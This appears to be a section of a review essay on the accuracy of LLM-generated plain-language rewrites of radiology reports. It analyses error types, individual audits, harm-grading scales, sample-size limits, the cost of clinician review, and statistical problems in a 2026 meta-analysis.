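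Showing patients both versions might also help them spot omissions, such as the follow-up scan missing from the reassuring nodule rewrite, but only if they read the harder original closely. Linking each sentence of the rewrite to the matching part of the original might make omissions easier to see.

*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (2026) advises screening programmes to consider issuing two documents, a full clinical report and a version for the patient. It describes a woman who opened her report at 8:30 one evening, a day or two before her appointment, and found the words "splenic artery aneurysm". An online search convinced her that she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death. She had no number to call, so she drove to the emergency room. A plain explanation next to the term, or a number to call, might have saved her the trip.

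## Errors in rewrites and the harm they could do

Researchers learn about errors in rewrites mostly from audits, in which clinicians check rewrites against the original reports and count the faults.

### Six kinds of error

These examples are invented. The original report concerns a patient with a cough and a small nodule in the right lung.

| Kind of error | Original report | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
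| Omission | "Follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months is recommended." | No mention of another scan |
| Invention | One nodule and nothing else | "There are also signs of an old infection." |
| Changed meaning | "Right upper lobe" | "The upper part of your left lung" |
| Lost uncertainty | "Probably a scar" | "The spot is a scar." |
| Unsupported cause | Cough listed as the reason for the scan | "The spot is causing your cough." |
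| False reassurance | A repeat scan recommended | "This is nothing to worry about." |

Researchers usually call inventions "hallucinations", and some use that word for any statement the original report doesn't support. The kinds of error also overlap. If a rewrite replaces the advice to have another scan with "This is nothing to worry about", auditors have to decide whether to count one error or two.

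Errors that change a report's meaning can be trivial or alarming. *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* (Khazanchi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that described "fatty atrophy" of the back muscles, meaning that fat has replaced wasted muscle. GPT-4 wrote that the muscles had "lost some of their normal fat content", which is nearly the opposite. The researchers graded this error as minor because it would hardly affect treatment.

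GPT-3.5 made a worse mistake in *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, by Park, Oh and colleagues. It turned "HLD", short for herniated lumbar disc, into "high-grade dysplasia", a term for abnormal cells that can become cancer. A patient with a slipped disc who looked that up would be frightened. According to *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, changing the side, a measurement, the BI-RADS category or the recommendation in a breast imaging report can cause false reassurance, needless anxiety or delayed follow-up.

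A summary can falsely reassure a patient even when every finding is present and correct, which makes the error hard to audit. Sunshine and colleagues' prompt told GPT-4 not to downplay or exaggerate abnormalities. Their neuroradiologists found no invented information in 30 summaries and reported missing information in only 5% of their 120 responses. But in 18% of responses they said a summary underemphasised something significant, such as a blocked artery or a compressed nerve root, and in 12% they said it overemphasised something minor.

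### How auditors count errors

An error rate depends on what the researchers divide by. Park and colleagues took 685 spine MRI reports from a hospital in Seoul and had GPT-3.5 write three texts from each: a summary, a version for patients and a recommendation for the next step. Two radiologists found clinically significant inventions in 23 cases. The paper gives the rate as 1.12%, which is 23 out of all 2,055 texts. But the patient version was wrong in all 23 cases, and in 14 of them it was the only text affected. For the text a patient would read, the rate is three times as high:

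> 23 ÷ 685 = 3.4%

A low error rate per sentence can add up over a whole note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of GP consultations. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences had no support in the transcript. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so that is roughly two unsupported sentences for every five notes.

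Some researchers count errors and others count texts with at least one error. Proff and colleagues found eight potentially harmful errors in six of Mixtral's 60 rewrites. Checking each finding separately, as Lyu and colleagues did with their 25-point checklist, reveals many more omissions than an overall judgement.

How a study defines a serious error matters at least as much. Khazanchi and colleagues called an error major if it concerned a compressed nerve, signs of an unstable spine, the location or severity of any narrowing, earlier surgery, or anything else that could affect a decision about treatment. One of their original reports described the lower spine level by level, but GPT-4 summarized five levels as having "various degrees of narrowing", and the researchers graded this as a major omission.

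A surgeon planning an operation needs the details for each level but has the original report. A patient may only need to know where the worst narrowing is, so another auditor might have called the omission minor. A rewrite mentioned "a small area" at the base of the spine that needed another scan, but didn't say that the radiologist had called it a lesion. The same researchers graded this omission as minor, though some patients would probably consider it the more important of the two.

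### Two large audits of GPT-3.5

The largest audits described here tested a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they are mainly of historical interest. In Park and colleagues' study, 15 of the 23 inventions occurred where GPT-3.5 explained or simplified a medical term, and the other eight were misread abbreviations. For example, it described a disc protrusion as pressing on a nerve, though a disc can protrude without touching one. It also called a Schmorl's node, where disc material has pushed into the neighbouring bone, "a bone growth", which sounds like a tumour.

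The radiologists counted another 152 expressions as "potentially harmful", or 7.4% of the 2,055 texts, but the researchers say that these were slightly imprecise and generally wouldn't cause problems. The examples include "dye" for contrast, "neck MRI" for an MRI of the cervical spine, and "cord swelling" for cord oedema, all of which are reasonable plain language. "Swelling" for a thickened ligament is more misleading, because it suggests inflammation.

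In *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues, 2024), eight physicians checked 1,982 summaries of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports against the originals. They judged 1,967 safe and the other 15, or 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.2%), unsafe. They rated about 50 summaries poor or very poor in quality, so they must have considered most of those safe. Safety differed significantly between types of imaging.

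Each physician had to check about 248 summaries on average, or more if any summary had a second reader. With so many careful comparisons to make, they may have missed some errors.

Alabed and colleagues seem to have based their 0.9% rate of clinically significant errors entirely on these two audits. Their totals of 38 errors and 4,037 texts match the audits' combined figures (23 + 15 errors and 2,055 + 1,982 texts). If so, the 0.9% includes the 1,370 summaries and recommendations in the Seoul study that were not the patient version. Without them, the rate is 38 in 2,667, or 1.4%.

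### Audits of GPT-4 and later models

Khazanchi and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to rewrite 93 MRI reports of people who later had lower back surgery. The prompt asked only for "plain language that is easy to understand". One spine surgeon reviewed the rewrites and found a major omission in 35% of them and a major inaccuracy in 6%.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 examples of error-free rewrites and had it redo the 57 rewrites that contained errors. Major omissions fell from 33 to 4. Major inaccuracies fell from 6 to 2, though that could be due to chance. The new rewrites were about 75 words longer. Examples seem to be an easy and effective way to reduce omissions, but the researchers didn't redo the 36 error-free rewrites, so it's unclear whether the new prompt would have introduced errors into those.

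Anand and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 250 consecutive fistula MRI reports, and at least two clinicians checked each result. They concluded that 38 rewrites (15.2%) did not reflect the original report and that 29 (11.6%) contained hallucinations, typically a wrong position for the fistula. Some rewrites mentioned active Crohn's disease in patients whose fistula had a different cause, and some left out a hernia or a pelvic lump. The clinicians considered 2.4% of the rewrites mildly harmful.

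In *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma*, seven surgeons agreed that GPT-4o's explanations of 20 reports contained no major inaccuracies. Eight of the reports mentioned incidental findings, such as kidney cysts and a thickened oesophagus, and GPT-4o described them all as probably benign and recommended monitoring. The researchers regard this as a success, although simple kidney cysts usually need no monitoring and a thickened oesophagus is occasionally a sign of cancer. A stricter auditor would have counted these explanations as inventions unless the original reports gave the same advice.

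A 2026 audit, *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, covered 100 CT reports on patients with colorectal cancer, with explanations in English and Hindi. Radiologists rated 97% of the explanations accurate. One of the three failures wrongly assumed that the patient had had an operation. The other two could badly frighten a patient, because one mistook thickening left by surgery for a return of the cancer and the other presented a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the cancer had progressed.

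The audit found that the rewrites left out no cancer findings and none that called for action, but 39% left out minor incidental findings. In 6% these were lung lesions. The researchers class them as having little clinical impact, but bowel cancer often spreads to the lungs, so that classification is right only if the original report made clear that the lesions were harmless.

In another recent audit, two neuroradiologists checked for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise wording and found few clinically relevant errors, according to MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* (2026).

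| Audit | Model | Rewrites | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 685 | Two radiologists | Significant invention in 3.4% |
| Sterling and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1,982 | Eight physicians | 0.8% unsafe |
| Khazanchi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 93 | One surgeon | Major omission in 35%, major inaccuracy in 6% |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-4o | 250 | Panel of six clinicians | Hallucination in 11.6%, mild harm in 2.4% |
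| Proff and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60 | Two radiologists | No potentially harmful errors |

The table can't reliably show which models are safer, because the judges looked for different things in different kinds of report. It would rank GPT-3.5 as safer than GPT-4, which is very unlikely. To find out whether models are improving, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same reports and have the same people judge the rewrites by the same rules.

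### Grading the harm

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments on the same 25 consultations, changing the prompt or the workflow each time. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

Of the 191 unsupported sentences, they classed 43% as fabrications, 30% as negations (the note contradicted what someone had said), 17% as errors of context and 10% as errors about causes. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. Of the unsupported sentences, 44% were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

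The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but omissions were far more common. The doctors found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that checked only for false statements would miss most of the major errors.

For major errors, the researchers also graded how bad the consequences could be. This is a shortened version of their scale:

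| Level | If one patient is affected | If several patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or slight upset | – |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, or slight upset |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
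| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |

The last column matters for LLMs because they can repeat one error across many reports. If a radiologist forgets to mention a follow-up scan, the worst outcome is that one patient dies of a cancer the scan would have caught, which is "major" on this scale. A hospital prompt that leads the model to drop follow-up advice from many reports could make the same omission "catastrophic".

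Asgari and colleagues grade the harm an error could do if nobody corrects it, whereas the clinicians in Anand and colleagues' study assumed that somebody would. A rewrite that puts a fistula on the wrong side is therefore at worst mildly harmful by Anand's reasoning, but by Asgari's it could be a major error if it might mislead a surgeon. Asgari's assumption is safer for a text that goes straight to a patient.

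But their study is a limited guide to rewrites. The notes were for doctors, who had been in the room and could notice a mistake. The researchers also took the starting prompts from their own product, so they had an interest in showing that errors could be controlled.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to clinical text. Engineers use FMECA to list the ways a system can fail, and they usually score each one for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Scoring detectability is useful for rewrites because "high-grade dysplasia" in a report on back pain would puzzle any doctor who saw it, but nobody can tell that a rewrite has left out a follow-up scan without seeing the original report.

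### Why lay ratings don't reveal errors

Patients can catch an error unaided only if it contradicts the rest of the text or something they already know. A patient with a sore right knee will notice if the rewrite describes the left one. To catch almost any other error, patients would have to check the original report, and they are reading the rewrite because the original is too hard to understand.

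Readers in Proff and colleagues' study saw the original and three rewrites of each report, so an attentive reader might have noticed inconsistencies between them. But the readers rated only how understandable each text was, and Llama's rewrites scored almost as high as GPT-4o's despite containing more potentially harmful errors.

Only five of Llama's 60 texts were faulty, so the averages would barely have changed even if readers had noticed every error. Comparing the ratings of those five with the ratings of the other 55 would be more informative, and the researchers could do this with the data they have.

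Planting errors in an accurate rewrite would be a better test. Researchers could make one copy that leaves out the follow-up scan, one that names the wrong lung, and one that changes "probably" to "definitely". A fourth copy would contain an obvious contradiction, to check that people were reading carefully. Each reader would get one copy at random and rate its clarity and trustworthiness, and half the readers would also get the original report.

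If readers gave lower ratings only to the copy with the obvious contradiction, they would be paying attention but missing the errors that matter. Showing patients the original alongside the rewrite would work as a safeguard if readers who had the original also gave lower ratings to the other faulty copies.

The study most similar to this experiment is a Stanford one by Armstrong and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*. The researchers had ChatGPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write patient versions that were deliberately better or worse in clarity, content, certainty, tone and length. Eighty lay people graded 480 of these texts from 1 to 3 on each quality. Their grades agreed moderately with the intended ones (kappa 0.43), as did ChatGPT-5's (0.44).

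Lay people can therefore notice some deliberate faults when they have a checklist of what to look for. But clarity, tone and length are easy to judge without the original, and the 0.43 covers all five qualities, so we can't tell from it whether people noticed wrong content. Under the checklist's rule, a text is unsafe to send if it gets the lowest grade for any quality except length. The lay raters' own opinions on whether to send a text matched the rule only 73.5% of the time.

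### What a study of 30 reports can miss

If a proportion *p* of rewrites contain a clinically significant error, the chance that a study of *n* rewrites includes none is:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the pooled error rate of 0.9%, the chance that a sample of 30 rewrites contains no errors is 0.991³⁰, or 0.76. About three in four studies of that size would therefore find no errors, however careful the auditors were.

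The same formula shows which error rates a study can rule out when it finds no errors. If the true rate were 9.5%, a study of 30 rewrites would still find no errors 5% of the time. By the usual standard, zero errors in 30 is therefore compatible with any rate up to nearly one in ten. For *n* rewrites, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Rewrites checked | Chance of finding no errors if the true rate is 0.9% | Highest plausible rate if there are no errors |
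|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 76% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 58% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 332 | 5% | 0.9% |

The spinal trauma study, which found no major inaccuracies in 20 reports, belongs in the top row. Sunshine and colleagues' finding of no inventions belongs in the row for 30. Having four neuroradiologists read each summary makes it less likely that an error goes unnoticed, but it doesn't increase the number of summaries tested.

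In a pilot study with 16 patients, Anand and colleagues found no hallucinations in rewritten fistula reports. In the main study, which used a refined prompt, they found hallucinations in 11.6% of rewrites. If the pilot covered 16 rewrites and the rate was the same, there was a 14% chance of finding none, so the pilot result was not very surprising.

These figures assume that auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, the chance that they will find none in a study of 30 rewrites, when the true error rate is 0.9%, rises from 76% to 87%. The figures also apply only to reports like those in the sample. If a model always misreads a certain abbreviation, for example, the number of errors will depend on how often a department uses it.

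Comparing two models takes far more data. Researchers would need about 5,200 rewrites from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 0.9% to 0.45%. The Seoul audit and Sterling and colleagues' audit together had fewer rewrites than this comparison would need from one model.

### Should a clinician check every rewrite?

*ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* proposes that hospitals generate a rewrite alongside every original report and have an expert review it before release. Review is worthwhile because patients can't find the errors, a clinician with both texts can find many of them, and some are serious enough to matter even if they are rare.

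The cost depends on how rare they are:

> review time per error caught = minutes per rewrite ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

Suppose a review takes two minutes and catches 90% of serious errors. Both numbers are assumptions.

| Rate of serious errors | Rewrites read per error caught | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (pooled figure) | 123 | 4.1 hours |
| 3.4% (GPT-3.5 in Seoul) | 33 | 1.1 hours |
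| 8.3% (Llama in Bonn) | 13 | 27 minutes |

Spending half an hour of a radiologist's time to stop one potentially harmful error seems well worth it, but four hours is harder to justify if the radiologist could have spent them reading scans. At a hospital with 100,000 reports a year, checking each rewrite for two minutes would take about 3,300 hours, or the working time of roughly two full-time radiologists.

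The 90% may be optimistic. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they double-check ordinary reports. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to the same paper. At an error rate of 0.9%, someone checking 100 rewrites a day would see about one serious error a day, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. The two radiologists in Horr and colleagues' trial checked only one rewrite and still passed three unsupported conclusions. Tasneem and colleagues' two fellows often had doubts about different texts, so which errors are caught may depend heavily on who does the checking.

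Original reports contain errors too. The paper on quality assurance puts the error rate in busy departments as high as 15% to 20%, with 3% to 5% of those errors posing a real risk to patients. That is roughly 0.5% to 1% of reports, about the same as the pooled figure for rewrites. Hospitals accept this risk without having a second radiologist read every report, so it would be odd to insist that rewrites be perfect. However, rewrites add to the risk, because they repeat the original's mistakes and may introduce their own. The referrer might also catch an error in the original, but would have little reason to read the rewrite.

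Opponents of mandatory review can also argue that patients without a rewrite read the original report or paste it into a chatbot, whose answer nobody checks. In Chen and colleagues' study, rewrites raised the share of correct answers about the key findings by ten percentage points. If review delays rewrites or makes them too expensive to offer, the loss of understanding could affect many more patients than errors in unreviewed rewrites would. But patients who are confused by an original report at least have a reason to ask someone about it.

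Technical remedies could reduce the need for review, but some increase errors. Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 in 25 notes by improving the instructions. When they had the model list the facts before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under an ordinary structured prompt.

*Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) tested whether giving small models definitions from Wikipedia would keep their explanations accurate. The search sometimes returned an article on a different meaning of the same word, and irrelevant material got into the summaries. For one model, an automatic score for how well the original report supported each claim fell from 0.32 to 0.17 when definitions were added. When the clinical terms in the report were highlighted instead, without definitions,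 the score was 0.41.

Another option is to have a second model check the rewrite. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested the two models on ordinary reports. Comparing a rewrite with its original should be easier, because the original contains the correct information, and newer models may do better. In the Stanford study, ChatGPT-5's grades led to the same decision about sending a text as the reference grades in 88.1% of cases. That is probably good enough to choose which texts a clinician should look at first, but not to replace the clinician.

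The most sensible compromise is probably to focus review on the reports where an error would do most harm. A clinician could check every rewrite of a report that recommends follow-up, raises the possibility of cancer or leaves the diagnosis open, plus a random sample of the rest. A short checklist of side, size, certainty, causes and next steps would cover most of the errors described here. Software could also copy the radiologist's recommendation into the rewrite word for word, so the model can't omit it.

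Hospitals would still have to decide who checks the rewrites. Alabed and colleagues think radiologists are best placed to check technical accuracy and referring doctors to explain what a result means for the patient. They consider it unsettled who is responsible for releasing the text.

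## What pooling the studies shows

Most studies of rewrites are small, so it helps to combine their results. Alabed and colleagues did this in a meta-analysis published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Its averages are a good guide to the direction of the effects, but several are easy to misread.

### What went into the averages

The reviewers searched databases and preprint servers up to 11 November 2025 and found 2,385 records, from which 38 studies qualified. Together, these studies included 12,922 rewrites, 387 lay raters and 121 clinicians. The median per study was 17 lay raters or three clinicians, and three studies list no raters. None of the studies took place in the UK, according to the University of Sheffield's *AI set to make medical scan reports twice as easy to understand*.

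The total of 12,922 counts original reports, not rewrites, so it includes only three from Jeblick and colleagues, whose radiologists rated 45 rewrites. Nearly half the total, 6,174, comes from one study by Bai and colleagues, in which two clinicians assessed the output. According to Radiology Business' *Chatbots offer patients more appropriate MRI explanations than experts, study shows*, explaining MRI reports on patients with known tumours was only one of four tasks given to two chatbots. They also classified the lesions, judged whether surgery was necessary and recommended treatment.

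These are the main pooled results:

| Measure | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived comprehensibility | 2.00 points higher for rewrites | 1.54–2.46 | 11 |
| Accuracy, rated by clinicians | 4.45 out of 5 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 |
| Completeness | 4.53 out of 5 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 |
| Releasability | 3.93 out of 5 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 out of 5 | 3.06–4.51 | 6 |
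| Reading grade, CT | 6.2 grades lower | 5.5–6.9 | 7 |
| Reading grade, X-ray | 5.1 grades lower | 4.2–6.0 | 5 |
| Reading grade, MRI | 5.0 grades lower | 4.0–6.0 | 7 |
| Rewrites with any error | 7.2% | 5.1%–10.0% | 13 |
| Rewrites with a clinically significant error | 0.9% | 0.6%–1.5% | 2 |

The article's text gives 10 studies for the first row, but its plot shows 11, and the published numbers average 2.00 only if all 11 are included.

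### Random effects and heterogeneity

A plain average would give four readers in one study the same say as a hundred in another. If all the studies were measuring the same true difference, the best solution would be to weight each one by its precision. But a rewrite of a cancer CT may help readers much more than a rewrite of a dental X-ray. A random-effects analysis therefore assumes that each study has its own true difference, scattered around an overall average:

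> weight of a study = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

The standard error measures how much a study's result could vary by chance, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true differences between studies. When τ² is large relative to the standard errors, all the studies get nearly equal weight.

Accounting for between-study variance (τ²) makes the weights in the comprehensibility result more equal. With weighting by precision alone, the dental trial by Stephan, Bertsch and colleagues would contribute 32% of the result, and the four patients in Sunshine and colleagues' study less than 1%. With the review's τ² of 0.46, they contribute 11% and 4%.

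Researchers call variation between studies heterogeneity and often report it as I², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. I² was 89.3% for perceived comprehensibility, 87.2% for completeness and 96.3% for accuracy. These figures are very high, but I² is a proportion, so it can be high even when the studies differ little in absolute terms. τ is a better measure of the size of the differences. For perceived comprehensibility, τ was about 0.7 points on a five-point scale (the square root of 0.46).

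From τ one can estimate what a new study might find. The 2.26 comes from the *t* distribution, and 0.23 is the standard error of the pooled average:

> 2.00 ± 2.26 × √(0.46 + 0.23²) ≈ 0.4 to 3.6

The narrower interval in the table, 1.54 to 2.46, is only for the average benefit. A hospital that tries rewrites on its own reports and patients could see a barely noticeable benefit or a very large one.

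The reviewers suggest many possible reasons for the heterogeneity, including scan type, disease severity, the raters' experience and the model version. They couldn't adjust for any of these. They argue that the consistent direction of the results still supports their overall conclusions. For lay ratings that seems right, because all 11 differences favour the rewrite and only one confidence interval includes zero.

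Naidu and colleagues found a result in the same direction across 28 studies, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two reviews share studies. Apart from Bai's, the largest study in both reviews has 1,982 summaries.

### The 2.00 points mix two kinds of study

Alabed and colleagues say the 2.00-point difference comes from studies whose raters evaluated both versions. But three of the 11 studies compared separate groups of patients: Berigan's trial in Vermont, Gupta's trial with cancer patients, and the dental trial. This matters because the similarity between 2.00 and the 1.83 points in Horr and colleagues' trial seemed to show that the contrast effect adds little.

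Averaging the two kinds of study separately, using the review's own τ², gives about 1.7 points for the three with separate groups and about 2.2 for the other eight. A contrast effect would produce such a gap, but so could chance, since only three studies had separate groups and their results vary widely.

The disagreement is most striking between the two trials that randomly assigned patients to an AI version or the standard report. Gupta's trial found a difference of 2.90 points, while Berigan's found 0.66 (confidence interval −0.17 to 1.49). One likely reason is that Gupta's patients got either the original or the rewrite, whereas all of Berigan's could read the original and some also got a summary. The models and the reports differed too.

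Berigan's arrangement is closer to what most hospitals would offer, so the 0.66 estimate is more relevant than its place at the bottom of the plot suggests. But the estimate is based on 49 people, so the true benefit could be twice as large or zero.

### Clinicians' scores

The pooled accuracy score is 4.45, almost the same as the 27 studies' unweighted average of 4.44, but the studies are weighted oddly. The reviewers used the number of raters as the sample size, so Bai's study, with 6,174 reports and two raters, gets only 1.7% of the weight. Rogasch and colleagues' study of five PET-CT reports gets 5.9%, the most of any study, because its three raters gave nearly everything a 5 and the formula gives more weight to scores that vary less.

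The number of raters is worth considering, because two clinicians provide only two opinions, however many reports they read. But scores that cluster at 5, the top of the scale, may show only that the scale cannot separate good reports from better ones.

Lay readers rated both the originals and the rewrites, so their ratings can show which version scored higher. The accuracy scores cover only the rewrites, so the argument that the results consistently point in one direction doesn't apply to them.

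The reviewers seem to have forgotten to reverse one study's ratings when they pooled the harm scores. On the review's scale, 5 means no potential for harm, but in Jeblick and colleagues' wording, agreement meant that there was potential for harm. Their radiologists' median answer of "disagree" was therefore a fairly good result, yet the reviewers entered the study as 2.50, on the unsafe side of the midpoint. Reversing the item changes 2.50 to 3.50 and raises the pooled score from 3.79 to just under 4.

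Releasability has the least evidence of all the ratings. Of the 16 raters, 12 come from *Feasibility and acceptability of ChatGPT generated radiology report summaries for cancer patients* (2023), in which Chung, Zhang and colleagues asked physicians how likely they were to send patients GPT-3.5's summaries of five MRI reports. The physicians' average rating was 3.1. The other two studies had two raters each and averaged 4.11 and 4.49. Because the three studies count about equally, the pooled rating is 3.93, well above the average from the 12 physicians, who make up three-quarters of the raters.

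Compared with the pooled scores, Chung's study is also better evidence that doctors can consider a text accurate and still hesitate to release it. The pooled scores for accuracy and releasability come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them could be due to differences in the reports or the raters. Chung's physicians rated the same five summaries on every measure, giving them 4.0 for correctness, 4.1 for completeness, 3.5 for potential harm and 3.1 for sending.

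### 7.2%, 4.5% or 0.9%

The 13 studies behind the figure for any error found 353 faulty rewrites among 7,774. That is 4.5%, not 7.2%. Both figures are correct, and the difference comes from the weighting. Suppose one study finds 40 faulty texts among 1,000 and another finds 10 among 100:

| | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the texts | 50 ÷ 1,100 | 4.5% |
| Counting the studies equally | (4% + 10%) ÷ 2 | 7.0% |

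When the texts from all the studies are added together, the large study mostly determines the result. A random-effects analysis weights the studies more equally when their results disagree, so small studies with high error rates raise the average.

Bai's study is probably the large one. The other 37 studies have only 6,748 reports between them, so 13 studies could hardly reach 7,774 without it, unless the reviewers counted several texts per report. If Bai's is the large study, the 4.5% mostly reflects how two chatbots explained tumour MRIs. The 7.2% is a better summary of what a typical study found, though "any error" covers everything from missing details to invented ones, and the studies counted these in different ways. Anand and colleagues' 11.6% for hallucinations alone is above the upper end of the confidence interval.

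The 0.9% figure for clinically significant errors is even less reliable. It apparently comes from only two audits, one by Park and colleagues and one by Sterling and colleagues, and two-thirds of the texts in Park's audit were not the patient version.

*The ethics of simplification* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), which is not included in the pooled figure, reported a very different result. Radiologists checked reports that a model had rewritten at several US school-grade reading levels. Accuracy held steady from grade 13 down to grade 11 and then fell. At grade 7, 20% of the rewrites had an inaccuracy that could change the patient's treatment, mostly because the model had left something out, converted a term wrongly or generalised too far.

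The 20% error rate is more than 20 times the pooled rate, though grade 7 is close to the average reading grade of the rewrites in the meta-analysis, which was between 7.3 and 7.5. Part of the gap must come from stricter judging, but it still suggests that a hospital can't expect to get both the pooled reading grade and the pooled error rate.

Tang, Nagesh and colleagues favoured easier text. In *Generating colloquial radiology reports with large language models* (2024), they considered grade 8 the best balance between readability and accuracy. At that level, their model translated the findings with 88% accuracy and the impression with 93%. The remaining 7% to 12% is a lot of inaccuracy to accept for text that is three school grades easier to read.

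The University of Sheffield said in a press release that "around one per cent contained errors such as the incorrect diagnosis", but that rate covers only clinically significant errors. The release didn't mention that a typical study found some kind of error in about seven rewrites out of 100.

### Percentages to ignore

The same press release has patients finding rewrites "almost twice as easy to understand". This comes from the review's 87% improvement, which changes with the numbering of the answers:

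| Numbering of the answers | Original | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) to 5 (best) | 2.16 | 4.04 | 87% higher |
| 0 (worst) to 4 (best) | 1.16 | 3.04 | 162% higher |
| 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | 3.84 | 1.96 | 49% lower |

All three rows describe the same opinions. The alternative scorings are realistic, since Bozer and Pekçevik scored correctness from 0 and Maroncelli and colleagues used 1 as the best mark. The gap is 1.88 points in every row, so the difference in points is the figure to quote. The gap differs from 2.00 because the two averages come from different sets of studies, 14 for rewrites and 11 for originals.

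The review also has some minor numerical errors. The abstract gives a standard deviation of 1.20 for the rewrites and 0.94 for the originals, but the main text reverses them. The main text is probably right, because ratings of the originals varied more in ten of the 11 studies on the plot. This error doesn't affect the 2.00.

Several readability percentages don't match the scores beside them. For MRI, the average grade falls from 12.5 to 7.5, a 40% drop, but the article reports 21%. Reading Ease for MRI rises from 26.3 to 67.7, a 157% increase, but the article reports 72%. The reviewers may have averaged percentages from the separate studies, but the article doesn't explain the calculation. The grades themselves agree with the pooled differences, so they are safer to use. They fall from 13.4 to 7.3 for CT, from 12.4 to 7.3 for X-ray and from 12.5 to 7.5 for MRI.

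### Results from older models

OpenAI's models appear in 35 of the 38 studies, and most of these used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Alabed and colleagues found an average accuracy score of 4.77 for GPT-4 (ten studies) and 4.09 for GPT-3.5 (12 studies, p = 0.0002). Mostly different people rated the two models on different reports, so some of the gap may not be due to the models. But the gap is large, and it agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 kept more of the content of the same CT report than ChatGPT did.

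The models of 2026 are probably at least as accurate as GPT-4, but this scale can hardly show how much they have improved. GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 points below the maximum and GPT-4 scored 0.23 below it, so even a flawless model would score just 0.23 points higher than GPT-4.

The 0.9% comes from two audits, both of which tested GPT-3.5. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that Park's radiologists found, such as misreading an abbreviation. I am less confident that they make fewer omissions, since these also depend on the prompt and on how simple the text has to be. Even a better model will leave out most of a cancer CT if it has to explain it in 50 words.

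Lay ratings may depend less on the age of the model. Park's two lay readers rated GPT-3.5's rewrites much higher than Erdem and colleagues' volunteers rated GPT-5's. The two studies used different readers and questions, but evidently a newer model doesn't always get higher ratings.

Studies published since the review's search have been slow to test newer models. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability*, from April 2026, included far more patients than any study in the meta-analysis, but the model that possibly did best, DeepSeek-R1, was already in Bai's study. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a 2026 model in *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3*, but on only 12 PET-CT reports of lung cancer and lymphoma. Finding no errors in 12 reports would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%.
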